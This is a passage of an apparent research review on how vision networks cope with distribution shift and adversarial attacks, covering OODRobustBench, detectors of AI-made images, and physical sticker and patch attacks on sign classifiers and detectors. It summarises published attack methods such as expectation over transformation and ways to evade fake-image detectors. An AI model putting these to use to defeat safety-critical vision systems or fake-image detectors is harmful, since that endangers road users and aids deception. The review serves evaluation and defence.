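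Random changes still do considerable harm. They lowered the standard CIFAR-10 network's accuracy by 32 points, compared with 90 for the full search, and the standard ImageNet network's by 13 points, compared with 45. In the ViewFool experiments, ResNet-50 misclassified objects seen from random viewpoints more than half the time. Neither the one-pixel shifts nor the choice of camera positions in LIBERO-Plus involved a search.

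Those random ranges include larger changes than many cameras will ever undergo. A bolted-down camera may sag by two degrees but is unlikely to sag by 30, so an average over the whole range probably overstates its errors. Still, the single-camera robot model's success rate fell from 91.1% to 45.7% when the camera stayed in place and its aim changed by only 2 to 10 degrees.

A moving camera also gives a network many chances to fail, because it captures each object from a series of angles. If errors on different random versions of a picture were independent, the standard ImageNet network would label all ten versions correctly for only about 1% of pictures. The measured figure was 47.8%, so the errors are concentrated in certain pictures, and many objects are labeled correctly from most angles. But a system that reacts to every wrong label would still have trouble with about half of the pictures.

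A network can also handle random rotations and shifts well but do badly when an attacker chooses them. The CIFAR-10 network trained on random rotations and shifts correctly labels 90.9% of randomly altered pictures, slightly above its accuracy on unaltered ones. If the camera moves only at random, that network needs little further work on rotation. When an attacker chooses the rotation and shift for each picture, it mislabels four in ten.

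## Adversarial attacks on shifted images: OODRobustBench

Adversarial training teaches a network to resist attacks on ordinary images, and RobustBench then tests the network by attacking more images from the same source. In use, an attacker may instead alter a foggy image, or use a type of attack that was not part of the training. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) measures how much adversarial accuracy drops in these cases across 706 networks, almost all of them adversarially trained. Depending on the dataset and the norm, average adversarial accuracy fell by 18 to 27 percentage points on shifted images and by 18 to 42 points under unfamiliar attacks.

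### How the benchmark combines shifts and attacks

The benchmark has 23 dataset shifts. Fifteen are the ImageNet-C corruptions, each at five severities, and eight are collections of new pictures. CIFAR-10 networks are tested on two sets made by repeating the original collection process, a set of downsized ImageNet photographs, and CIFAR10-R, which contains downsized images of paintings, sculptures and other renditions. ImageNet networks are tested on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-R.

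The attack comes after the shift. If c(x) is the foggy version of picture x, the network has to label c(x) + δ correctly for every permitted δ. The norm and the limit are the ones it trained against, so only the pictures are new. The score for shifted images is

R_shift = ½ · R_corrupted + ½ · R_new,

where R_corrupted is the average adversarial accuracy over the 15 corruptions and five severities, and R_new is the average over the four new collections. Each new collection therefore counts for an eighth of the score and each corruption for a thirtieth, so renditions affect a CIFAR-10 network's score almost four times as much as fog does.

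The unfamiliar attacks use ordinary test pictures. There are six:

| Attack | What the attacker may do |
|---|---|
| Higher limit | Make larger changes under the norm used in training |
| Other norm | Stay within an ℓ2 limit if the network trained on ℓ∞, or the reverse |
| PPGD and LPA | Change any pixels, as long as the picture still looks similar by a measure called LPIPS |
| ReColor | Shift the colours |
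| stAdv | Move pixels by small distances |

LPIPS compares the features that another network extracts from two pictures. A network's score for unfamiliar attacks is the plain average over the six, and its overall score is the average of this and R_shift. The benchmark never applies an unfamiliar attack to a shifted picture, so it doesn't measure the loss from both at once.

OODRobustBench runs 86 evaluations on each network, 80 on ordinary and shifted images and six with unfamiliar attacks. For 706 networks that makes about 60,700 evaluations, too many to run with AutoAttack. OODRobustBench instead uses MM5, which is about 32 times faster and looks for the altered image on which the correct class has the smallest lead over the other classes.

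On ordinary pictures, MM5's results differed from AutoAttack's by 0.16 points on average across the public RobustBench networks. On shifted pictures, the difference was at most 0.4 points in a check on ten networks. PGD with 100 steps would have been a poor substitute because it overstated one network's adversarial accuracy on shifted pictures by 5.6 points.

### How far adversarial accuracy fell

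The table gives the average loss in points for each setting, followed by the adversarial accuracy of the network that did best on ordinary pictures.

| Setting | Average loss, shifted images | Average loss, unfamiliar attacks | Best network, ordinary images | Same network, shifted images | Same network, unfamiliar attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ 8/255 | 18 | 18 | 70.7% | 44.4% | 35.8% |
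| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 0.5 | 20 | 42 | 85.0% | 60.8% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ 4/255 | 27 | 22 | 59.8% | 23.6% | 29.9% |

The best CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network, BDM, was trained partly on images from an image generator. Its adversarial accuracy falls from 70.7% on ordinary images to 44.4% on shifted ones, for two reasons. Its accuracy without any attack falls from 93.2% to 76.0%, and an attacker doesn't need to change the images it already gets wrong. Its correct answers are also easier to flip, as 76% of them survive the attack on ordinary images but only 58% do on shifted ones. If 76% had still survived, its adversarial accuracy on shifted images would have been about 58%, so ordinary mistakes account for about 13 of the 26 points lost and weaker resistance to attack for the other 13.

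Some shifts cause much larger losses than the 18-point average for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks. The average loss was 38 points on CIFAR10-R, 32 on low-contrast images and 30 in fog. Fog and low contrast are also the corruptions that adversarially trained networks handle worst when there is no attack.

The 42-point loss for ℓ2 networks can't be compared directly with the 18-point loss for ℓ∞ networks, because the two groups were tested with different attacks. On CIFAR-10, the higher limit for ℓ∞ networks was 12/255, one and a half times the limit in training, while for ℓ2 networks it was 1, twice the limit in training. The ℓ2 networks were also tested with an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of 8/255, which can move a CIFAR-10 picture by an ℓ2 distance of up to 1.74, more than three times their training limit. Some loss was also certain in advance, because an attacker with a higher limit can still make every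 change the lower limit allows.

### Whether robust networks lose more

The OODRobustBench team found that networks with higher adversarial accuracy on ordinary images lose more of it under the shifts, and concluded that progress on the standard test brings only "diminishing returns". Their table of selected CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks runs from BDM, ranked first on ordinary images, to a small network from 2020 called FBF, ranked 111th. The published scores give these losses, in points and as a share of each network's starting score:

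| Network | Ordinary images | Loss on shifted images | Loss under unfamiliar attacks | Overall loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BDM | 70.7% | 26.3 points (37%) | 34.9 points (49%) | 30.6 points (43%) |
| FBF | 43.3% | 18.0 points (42%) | 18.5 points (43%) | 18.3 points (42%) |

BDM loses far more points than FBF, but it started with a higher score, and the two networks lose almost the same share of their starting scores overall. BDM loses a smaller share than FBF on shifted images and a larger share under unfamiliar attacks. The claim that more robust networks are more fragile therefore has some support for unfamiliar attacks, but for shifted images it holds only if losses are measured in points.

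"Diminishing returns" would also mean that each further point on the standard test brings a smaller gain than the one before, but the table shows no sign of this. From FBF to TRADES, a well-known method that scores 52.6% on ordinary images, each extra point comes with 0.68 points on shifted images. From TRADES to BDM, it comes with 0.71. Under unfamiliar attacks, the rate is 0.18 for the first stretch and 0.51 for the second. These are only three networks out of hundreds, but "partial returns" would describe them better, because gains on ordinary images have carried over to shifted ones at a steady rate of about 70%.

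### Rank changes and a collapse under noise

The network HE ranks 70th on ordinary images but third in the overall score for shifts and unfamiliar attacks. Its advantage comes entirely from the unfamiliar attacks, under which it scores 46.2%, while networks with similar scores on ordinary images get between 26% and 32%. On shifted images it scores 32.4%, much like its neighbours in the ranking. HE's training method constrains the length of the features and weights in the network's last layer, which may make the network harder to fool in general. However, OODRobustBench ran the unfamiliar attacks with the same settings on every network, so a design that happens to hinder those particular attacks would also score well. Telling the two explanations apart would require an attack tailored to HE.

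By contrast, a network trained by a method called HAT fell from 22nd to 57th. Its adversarial accuracy dropped by 46 points, to about 15%, on pictures with Gaussian noise, while the average network lost nine points. The drop was 43 points with impulse noise and 38 with shot noise, compared with averages of 12 and eight.

The collapse is weak evidence about HAT as a method, because only one of the four HAT-trained networks that RobustBench has for this setting collapsed. The other three include a smaller network that also trained on extra synthetic pictures. The OODRobustBench team did see consistent collapses in networks trained with AutoAugment and IDBH, two techniques for varying the training pictures. They suspect an image operation that only these two techniques use, but they haven't identified the cause.

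The drop of 35 places also exaggerates the effect on HAT's overall score. Three of the 15 corruptions are noise, corruptions make up half of the score for shifted images, and that score makes up half of the total. If the network had lost only as much as the average network under noise, its overall score would have been about 34.3% instead of 32.6%. But the networks ranked 27th to 57th are within 2.2 points, so a small change in the overall score moves a network past dozens of others.

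### When the standard score can stand in for the missing one

For most dataset shifts, a network's adversarial accuracy on ordinary images predicts its adversarial accuracy on shifted ones, with a straight line explaining more than 90% of the variation between networks. Croce and colleagues had seen similar trends in 39 networks under three shifts. According to the OODRobustBench project page, known trends in clean accuracy gave little reason to expect this relationship, since networks with higher clean accuracy often have lower adversarial accuracy. Clean accuracy alone doesn't predict adversarial accuracy on shifted CIFAR-10 images.

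The correlation is much lower for CIFAR10-R, ImageNet-A, noise, fog and contrast, and it drops further when the weaker networks are excluded. The team trained 519 of the 706 networks, many with similar methods, and these mostly follow the trend. The networks that depart from it are mainly strong ones from other laboratories, which used more varied methods. A high correlation across all 706 networks can therefore overstate how well the standard score distinguishes between the few that a buyer would consider.

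A network's standard robustness score predicts its resistance to an unfamiliar attack better when that attack resembles the standard one. A linear fit on the score explains more than 70% of the variation when the attacker uses a higher limit or the other ℓp norm, and the score also predicts resistance to colour changes well. It predicts resistance to PPGD poorly and, for CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ networks, explains almost none of the variation under LPA and stAdv. A developer can use a RobustBench score to guess which of two networks will better resist a somewhat stronger pixel attack, but has to run a separate test for attacks that spatially distort the image.

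Even where the standard score ranks networks correctly, it gives the wrong level of adversarial accuracy on shifted pictures. Finding the line that relates the standard score to accuracy on shifted pictures requires measuring a set of networks on them, which may be possible without labels. OODRobustBench measured how often two networks give the same answer to attacked pictures. Agreement on ordinary pictures predicted agreement on shifted ones almost perfectly for one new CIFAR-10 collection and nearly as well for impulse noise. An operator with a few thousand unlabelled pictures from a new site could use such a relationship to estimate adversarial accuracy there.

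The team also extended each line to a hypothetical network with 100% adversarial accuracy on ordinary images:

predicted ceiling = slope · 100 + intercept.

| Setting | Ceiling, shifted images | Highest listed score | Ceiling, unfamiliar attacks | Highest listed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 66% | 44.4% | 52% | 46.7% |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 71% | 60.8% | 35% | 36.7% |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 43% | 23.6% | 52% | 30.1% |

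For fog on ImageNet, the slope is only about 0.1, so a gain of ten points on the standard test comes with a gain of about one point in fog. If these linear trends hold for present methods, a network with a perfect standard score would still fail on 29% to 34% of shifted CIFAR-10 images under attack, depending on the norm, and on 57% of shifted ImageNet images under attack.

The ceilings are extrapolations, not hard limits. In the CIFAR-10 ℓ2 setting, the best listed network already scores 36.7% under unfamiliar attacks, above the estimated ceiling of 35%. The lines for unfamiliar attacks fit the data loosely, so those ceilings are the least reliable. The ceilings for shifted images are based on better fits, but they are extrapolated far beyond the data. The leading CIFAR-10 ℓ∞ network on RobustBench in April 2026 scored 73.71%, only three points above BDM. At the rate of improvement between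 FBF and BDM, it would score about 46% or 47% on shifted images.

Most of the remedies the team examined, including extra data and more varied training images, did little to lift networks above the lines. Three adversarial training methods, including HE, put networks 9 to 16 points above the line for unfamiliar attacks, but none gained anything comparable on shifted images.

Training for distribution shift doesn't protect against attacks either. CARD-Deck, the top network on RobustBench's corruption leaderboard when the team tested it, labels 83.5% of shifted CIFAR-10 pictures correctly without an attack and 0.5% with one. Zou and Liu, in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Out-of-distribution Generalization Models* (2023), found the same for methods that train on several kinds of picture, such as photographs and sketches, to cope with a new kind. Under PGD, networks trained with these methods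 had accuracies close to zero on most of the datasets tested. Networks with ordinary training did equally badly, so the methods had added almost no protection. Two methods that Zou and Liu designed to handle both shift and attacks averaged more than 53%.

### Detectors of AI-made images

A detector of AI-made images estimates how likely it is that a picture came from an image generator. In everyday use, these detectors face both distribution shifts and attacks. Journalists and moderators apply them to pictures that online platforms have shrunk and recompressed, and people who spread fakes have a reason to defeat the detectors. Researchers often score detectors by AUC, the probability that the detector rates a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real picture. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect detector has an AUC of 1.

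Budhkar, Dhara and Sheth (2026), in *The Deployment Gap in AI Media Detection*, tested a detector built on CLIP, a widely used vision network, under simulated platform processing (resizing, recompression and screenshot-like distortion). An attacker made small changes, designed to survive this processing, to part of each fake.

| Condition | AUC | Fakes labelled real |
|---|---|---|
| Clean pictures | 0.996 | 5.5% |
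| One change shared by many pictures | 0.923 | 34.5% |
| A separate change for each picture | 0.705 | 78.0% |

The direction of the result is plausible, but its size is uncertain. Budhkar and colleagues describe their data as balanced between real and fake pictures. A detector that misses 78% of the fakes in a balanced test can be at most 61% accurate, yet they report an accuracy of 88.5%. A second set of results for the same detector gives an AUC under attack of 0.938, with 36% of fakes missed. The baseline task was also easy, with fakes from a single generator and only ten text prompts. The tables leave out pictures that were processed but not attacked, so they don't show how much harm the processing does by itself.

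Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), who are not the OODRobustBench team, measured that missing condition on real platforms in *Bridging the Gap Between Ideal and Real-world Evaluation*. They sent 10,000 real and 10,000 AI-made pictures two to six times each through messaging and social apps, including WhatsApp, WeChat, Facebook and X. They also copied the pictures by printing and scanning them or by photographing prints, screens and projections. The table gives the share of AI-made pictures that four of their 17 detectors caught.

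| Detector | Original files | After sharing | After scanning or re-photographing |
|---|---|---|---|
| DRCT-ConvB | 93.5% | 92.8% | 64.3% |
| AIDE | 79.0% | 74.7% | 76.0% |
| DIRE | 89.7% | 90.3% | 1.4% |
| DNF | 90.6% | 91.0% | 0.1% |

All four coped well with sharing, but another detector, SAFE, lost 97 points. DIRE's score hardly changed after repeated sharing, but it failed almost completely on scanned and re-photographed pictures. It still labelled 98.9% of the real pictures correctly because it called nearly everything real, so a newsroom that checked only for real pictures wrongly flagged as fake would have missed the failure. These figures probably overstate the detectors' performance, since the team had fine-tuned nearly all of them on part of the same dataset.

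Smaller experiments also give conflicting results on how much ordinary processing matters. *Déjà VAE* (2026) reports that resizing with recompression, or mild blur, lowers trained detectors' scores by 19 to 27 points. *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?* (2026) tested a detector that runs each picture through part of an image generator and measures how well the result matches the original. Heavy JPEG compression lowered its AUC only from 0.825 to 0.776. When a different network did the matching, compression raised the AUC from 0.740 to 0.762. Finding a detector's score on compressed pictures therefore requires testing that exact version.

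### Detectors on pictures from real circulation

Pictures that have circulated online differ from laboratory fakes in more than compression. They come from newer or unknown generators, and many are real photographs with a small edit. For *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025) collected 1,975 images, 45 hours of video and 56.5 hours of audio that people had flagged as possibly fake in 2024. Three openly available image detectors did little better than guessing:

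| Image detector | AUC on its original test data | AUC on circulating images |
|---|---|---|
| UFD | 0.94 | 0.56 |
| DistilDIRE | 0.99 | 0.52 |
| NPR | 0.98 | 0.53 |

Chandra and colleagues report average losses of 45% for images, 50% for video and 48% for audio. These percentages understate the damage because they are measured from zero, and guessing already scores 0.5. The image detectors lost about 92% of their advantage over guessing.

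The December 2024 version of the best commercial image detector was 82% accurate. Nearly everything it flagged was fake, but it missed 29% of the fakes. The team estimates that trained human analysts would reach at least 90%, based on how often its own labellers agreed. The test is harder than a random sample of online pictures, since people mostly submitted material they couldn't judge themselves. It covers only images with realistic faces.

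Results from October 2026 show that newer detectors still have the problem. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) followed news events and fact-checks to collect 600 AI-made or AI-edited images and 638 real photographs of similar subjects for *WildAIGC-Bench*. They scored systems by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of fakes caught and the share of real photographs accepted. Ten specialised visual detectors averaged 58%, where guessing gives 50%, and caught only 28% of the fakes. All ten scored below their own averages on eight other benchmarks, and their ranking changed. The two detectors with the highest averages on those benchmarks, 95.0% and 92.3%, ranked fourth and sixth on *WildAIGC-Bench*, with 60.6% and 55.9%.

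General-purpose models that accept both pictures and text did better, averaging 73%. The best, Gemini 3.8 Flash, reached 79%, wrongly flagging fewer than 2% of the real photographs but missing 40% of the fakes. Some of these models can use information about the events pictured. Kimi K3 correctly identified a picture of the Hollywood sign in a wildfire as fake, partly on the grounds that the sign had survived. Resizing and recompression don't remove this kind of clue, but it doesn't help with edited photographs of events the model has no information about.

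## Stickers on stop signs and the datasets of photographed patches

Before a printed adversarial pattern reaches a network, the printer shifts its colours and the camera adds blur and noise, while the distance, angle and light change from one picture to the next. In 2016 and 2017 researchers argued about whether adversarial examples could survive these changes. Many can, especially if the attacker plans for the changes, but success rates are usually well below those in digital tests. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used networks that are now long out of date, so their success rates are a poor guide to current systems, but they show how much the choice of test can change the result.

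### Printed pictures photographed with a phone

In *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016), Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio printed altered ImageNet pictures on an office printer and photographed the pages with a handheld phone, roughly straight on, in normal indoor light. A program then cropped and straightened each picture and passed it to Inception v3, a classifier from 2015. Each experiment used 102 pictures.

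They measured the destruction rate, which is the share of successful digital attacks that stop working after printing and photography:

d = N(clean right, file wrong, photo right) / N(clean right, file wrong).

N is the number of pictures, "clean" is the unaltered picture, "file" is the altered image file, and "photo" is a photograph of that file's printout. The table gives results for randomly chosen pictures and changes of up to 16 brightness levels.

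| Attack | Accuracy on altered files | Accuracy on photographs of them | Destruction rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, one step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 12.5% |
| Basic iterative, many small steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 40.4% |
| Least-likely class, many small steps | 1.0% | 60.0% | 72.2% |

The last attack pushes the network towards the class to which it assigns the lowest probability. It fooled the network most often when the images were supplied as files and least often when they were printed and photographed. Kurakin and colleagues think that attacks with many steps rely on subtler patterns, which printing and photography easily destroy. Inception also misclassified 20% to 29% of the clean pictures after printing and photography, so the attack didn't cause all of the errors.

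When the team used only pictures on which the digital attack had worked and the network was at least 80% sure of its wrong answer, the destruction rate fell to 5.1% for FGSM but rose to 60.0% for the basic iterative attack and 87.5% for the least-likely-class attack.

*Imperceptible Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (2024) repeated the experiment with six pictures and a newer phone, and got a different result for FGSM. Printing destroyed ordinary FGSM and PGD perturbations at limits of 2 to 16 levels, but versions of the attacks that accounted for printing and photography often reduced accuracy to zero. The failure of a digital attack after printing is therefore weak evidence that a network is safe from printed attacks.

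### Whether distance and angle defeat the attack

Kurakin and colleagues photographed flat pages from the front, but a car sees a sign from many distances and angles. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) tested whether this matters in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*. They attacked YOLO, a widely used detector. A detector finds objects in a scene and draws a box around each, while a classifier only labels a picture. They altered 100 pictures of stop signs with three digital attacks, printed them on A4 paper and photographed them from two distances. The table gives the share of signs that YOLO detected.

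| Printed sign | From 0.5 m | From 1.5 m |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 65% | 28% |
| FGSM | 57% | 29% |
| Iterative attack | 29% | 27% |
| L-BFGS, a slower optimisation | 34% | 33% |

At half a metre, two of the attacks roughly halved the detection rate. At 1.5 metres, YOLO detected the altered signs about as often as the unaltered ones. Lu and colleagues also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO misclassified one altered sign as a sports ball in two frames and classified it correctly in the others. They argued that a car that took a majority vote over the frames would rarely be fooled.

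The evidence was weaker than the title's claim. YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs at 1.5 metres, so that comparison depends on the minority it detected. Distance also didn't always weaken the attack. When the team used FGSM against a separate sign classifier, the detection rate for altered signs was 70% of the rate for unaltered signs at 0.5 metres, and only 23% when both were at 1.5 metres. Most importantly, none of the attacks had been designed to work at more than one distance. Lu and colleagues asked whether anyone could make an example that stays adversarial under most viewing conditions.

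### Expectation over transformation

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, showed that the answer was yes. Their method, expectation over transformation, judges an altered object by its average effect over many simulated views. It looks for the altered version x′ that maximises

E[log P(y* | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x))], with t drawn at random from T.

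Here x is the original object or picture and y* is the wrong class the attacker wants. T is a collection of possible changes in angle, distance, lighting, camera noise and printed colour, and t is one of them. P is the probability the network gives to the wrong class, and E is the average over the random changes. The second term, weighted by λ, penalises visible differences d between the altered and original versions after both undergo the same change.

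The logarithm heavily penalises a pattern that fails from some views. Suppose one pattern gives the wrong class a probability of 0.99 from the front and 0.01 from the side, while another gives it 0.6 from both. The average logarithm is −2.31 for the first pattern and −0.51 for the second, so the method ranks the second higher, even though it is much weaker from the front.

In simulation, Athalye and colleagues altered 1,000 2D images, and Inception v3 classified 96.4% of random views, on average, as the attacker's target class. For 200 altered versions of ten 3D objects, the average was 83.4%. The team then 3D-printed two objects and photographed each 100 times from different sides.

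| Printed object | Attacker's class | Another wrong class | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turtle, meant to look like a rifle | 82% | 16% | 2% |
| Baseball, meant to look like an espresso | 59% | 31% | 10% |

Inception labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. The result is strong evidence against the objection about angle, because the simulated turtle could turn in any direction. It is weaker evidence against the objection about distance, because the simulated camera moved only between 2.5 and 3.0 units away, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance. The method gives no guarantee for views outside T, and a wider range of views generally requires a more visible change.

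### Black and white stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, tested a much wider range of distances. They used a similar average, but included photographs of real signs taken under different conditions as well as simulated changes. They also restricted the alteration to small areas of the sign, producing a few black and white stickers that resembled graffiti.

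They tested two sign classifiers that they had built themselves, one for US signs and one for German signs with US stop signs added. The stickers were meant to make the first network read "Speed Limit 45" and the second "Speed Limit 80". In the laboratory, the team photographed the sign from 15 positions, 5 to 40 feet away (1.5 to 12 metres) and at angles of up to 60 degrees. In the road test, they filmed from a car that approached from about 250 feet (76 metres) at up to 20 miles per hour, and analysed every tenth frame. The success rate is

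The attack success rate is the fraction of views in which the network classifies the stickered sign as the target, counting only views in which it classifies the clean sign as "stop".

| Test | US classifier | German classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory, 15 positions | 100% | 80% |
| Video from a moving car | 84.8% | 87.5% |

With 15 positions, each photograph counts for almost seven percentage points. The choice of sticker also mattered, since another graffiti-like design worked from only ten positions. Still, a majority vote over frames wouldn't have protected either classifier in the road test.

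Lu, Sibai and colleagues replied in October 2017 with *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*. They ran the detectors YOLO and Faster R-CNN on Eykholt and colleagues' own pictures and videos, and both detected the stickered signs about as well as ordinary ones. Lu's group pointed out that Eykholt's team had cropped every picture to the sign and resized it to the classifier's input of 32 by 32 pixels, which removes most of the effect of distance. A detector has to find the sign in the image, its boxes are often slightly off, and it also sees the surroundings.

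The cropping explains part of the success rate. Eykholt and colleagues had controlled the crops by hand, and when they used partly random ones instead, the share of pictures given the attacker's label fell to 70% for the US classifier and 60% for the German one. But the classifiers still mislabeled 90% and 100% of the pictures, respectively, and any wrong label is dangerous if it makes a car miss a stop sign.

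Lu and colleagues had claimed only that nobody had yet shown a physical attack on a detector. Within two months, researchers including Lu's own group had shown one. Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, made patterns that fooled both YOLO and Faster R-CNN, including on physical objects, though the changes had to be large. Eykholt and colleagues also extended their method to YOLO. By the end of 2017, both groups had shown that physical attacks on detectors were possible, but neither had measured how often they would work across ordinary streets.

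### How ℓp defences cope with stickers

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether defences against ℓp attacks also protect against stickers. They used 40 pictures of stop signs and the sticker areas from Eykholt and colleagues' attack, but added the stickers digitally. They compared ordinary training with ℓ∞ adversarial training, randomised smoothing and their own defence. Randomised smoothing, which works best against ℓ2 attacks, classifies many copies of a picture with random noise added and takes a vote. Their own defence is adversarial training on pictures partly covered by a rectangle whose contents and position the attacker chooses.

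| Training | Stop signs, no attack | Stop signs, stickers | All signs, ℓ∞ attack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 100% | 25% | 24.7% |
| ℓ∞ adversarial training | 97.5% | 42.5% | 86.8% |
| Randomised smoothing | 100% | 62.5% | – |
| Rectangle training | 100% | 90.5% | – |

This is the most direct evidence that an ℓp score doesn't measure robustness to physical attacks. Adversarial training raised accuracy under the ℓ∞ attack by 62 points, but accuracy with stickers by only 17.5. The exact figures are uncertain because the test is small, with each stop sign counting for 2.5 points, and because the ℓ∞ column also includes many other signs. But these limits can't plausibly explain why rectangle training did so much better than ℓ∞ training.

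The same team also ran tests on photographs of ten people's faces. When a patch covered 5% of the picture, an ordinary face recogniser was 80.7% accurate and an ℓ∞-trained one only 48.3%. The ranking reversed under an ℓ∞ attack with a limit of eight levels, where the ordinary network was 0% accurate and the ℓ∞-trained one 73.6%. On traffic signs, however, ℓ∞ training improved accuracy with patches of that size from 75.9% to 86.9%. The ℓp score is therefore not a reliable guide to whether a defence helps or harms against patches.

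A patch breaks the ℓp assumption because it makes large changes in a small area. A square of 7 by 7 pixels covers about 5% of a picture of 32 by 32, or 147 of its 3,072 values. If an attacker changes each of these by half the brightness range, the ℓ∞ distance is about 128 levels, 16 times the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The ℓ2 distance is

0.5 · √147 = 6.1,

or 12 times the usual limit of 0.5. Yet 95% of the picture is unchanged, and a person can still read the sign.

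Raising the limit doesn't solve the problem. If every pixel could change by half the brightness range, an attacker could turn any picture into the same uniform grey, and no network could label it. Wu and colleagues trained networks with a much lower limit of 32 levels, and those networks still got more than 90% of the unaltered stop signs wrong. Their rectangle attack instead limits the area an attacker can change and lets the pixels inside it vary freely.

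Rectangle training lowered accuracy on the full set of unaltered traffic signs from 98.7% to 92.5%. On faces, networks trained with rectangles covering about 10% of the picture fell to between 24% and 44% accuracy when a patch covered 25% of it. Wu and colleagues regard their digital stickers as somewhat stronger than real ones, which have to work after printing and from different views. The accuracies they measured under attack may therefore be too low, and finding out by how much requires photographs of real stickers.

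### APRICOT: printed patches in public places

*APRICOT* (Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2019) is a dataset of 1,011 photographs of printed patches in public places. The team printed 60 patches, each ten inches (25 centimetres) across, and 20 volunteers photographed them with phones. The patches target three detectors and are meant to make them report an object that isn't there, such as a person, a cat or a suitcase. *Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches, which help researchers test methods for finding and removing patches.

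The table compares patches digitally pasted into pictures with photographed ones. Each detector was tested on the patches designed for it. "Target" means the detector reported the object the attacker wanted, and "any" means it reported some object at the patch.

| Detector | Target, digital | Target, photographed | Any, digital | Any, photographed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 50% | 17% | 89% | 43% |
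| SSD | 23% | 6% | 70% | 20% |
| RetinaNet | 39% | 3% | 78% | 29% |

Patch size contributes to these losses, along with printing and photography. Larger patches work better, and the digital patches covered 5% to 25% of the picture, while the photographed ones usually covered about 2%. Among the Faster R-CNN patches that covered less than a tenth of the picture, the detector reported the target for 7% of the digital ones and 15% of the photographed ones, and it reported any object for 80% and 41%, respectively. Size therefore accounts for much of the loss in the "target" columns and less of the loss in the "any" columns.

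The "any" columns may also include ordinary mistakes. The detectors often mistook round patches for umbrellas or frisbees and square ones for televisions or books, which suggests that they responded partly to the shape of the paper. The dataset provides little evidence about steep angles, because only 1.5% of the photographs show a patch from more than 45 degrees to the side.

APRICOT is valuable because its printing, light and camera noise are real, but it is limited by its fixed patches. They were designed for three older networks, so a developer who tests a new detector on them is measuring a transfer attack. Such attacks can fail for reasons unrelated to the new network's robustness. For example, patches designed for Faster R-CNN never made SSD report the target in the photographs.

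### REAP: patches rendered onto real signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) draws patches onto photographs of real signs instead of printing them. It can add any patch realistically, so a researcher can design a new attack for each network. The benchmark covers 14,651 signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world.

For each sign, the team measured how it is tilted and how it is lit. The tilt comes from matching points on the sign's outline to those of a standard sign. The lighting comes from comparing the brightness of the photographed sign with that of a clean digital image of it. A patch with pixel values P then appears in the picture as

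P′ = α · P + β,

where α sets the contrast and β the brightness. If a shaded sign has an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.1, black (0) becomes 0.1 and white (1) becomes 0.5. The patch keeps its pattern but loses 60% of its contrast.

To check the method, Hingun and colleagues photographed 44 pairs of real signs, with and without a printed patch, and compared the real patches with rendered ones. Correcting for perspective placed the patch's corners about a third more accurately than just moving and resizing the patch.

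They then compared REAP-S, a version that groups the signs into 11 shapes and sizes, with the simpler kind of test common in earlier work, which pastes a clean drawing of a sign onto a random background and rotates it by up to 15 degrees. In both tests, the attacker knows the network and designs one patch for a whole class of signs. An attack succeeds if the detector finds the sign without the patch but misses or mislabels it with the patch. The small patch measures 10 by 10 inches, and the large one has two pieces, each 10 by 20 inches. On a stop sign 36 inches across, these would cover about 9% and 37% of the surface.

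| Detector | Small patch, simple test | Small patch, REAP-S | Large patch, simple test | Large patch, REAP-S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, patch-trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, patch-trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, patch-trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

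The simple test made attacks look stronger in every case, by up to 61 percentage points. It can also make comparisons between detectors misleading. The small patch works equally well against patch-trained YOLOF and ordinary Faster R-CNN in the simple test, but on REAP-S it works a third as often against YOLOF as against Faster R-CNN. Hingun and colleagues also found no clear relationship between attack success rates in the two tests across different classes of sign.

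Lighting explains much of the gap. Without the lighting step, attack success rose by 14 points against Faster R-CNN and 23 points against YOLOF. Geometry mattered less. Most earlier digital tests had included some rotation and resizing but left the patch at full contrast.

Hingun and colleagues' conclusion that patch attacks are less effective than people had believed is fair for small patches, but large patches still succeeded on more than 80% of signs against the ordinary detectors. They also claim that visible patches fool an undefended detector on fewer than 28% of signs, which seems to conflict with their own results for REAP-S, where the lowest figure is 28.0%.

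The results for patch-trained DINO need some caution because, on the full REAP benchmark, it missed 9.4% of signs without a patch but only 1.8% of signs with a small one. A patch should not make a sign easier to find. Hingun and colleagues suspect that the network had partly learned to associate patches with signs, and they say the result needs more research, even though stronger attacks didn't break the network.

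### Whether real attackers would use these methods

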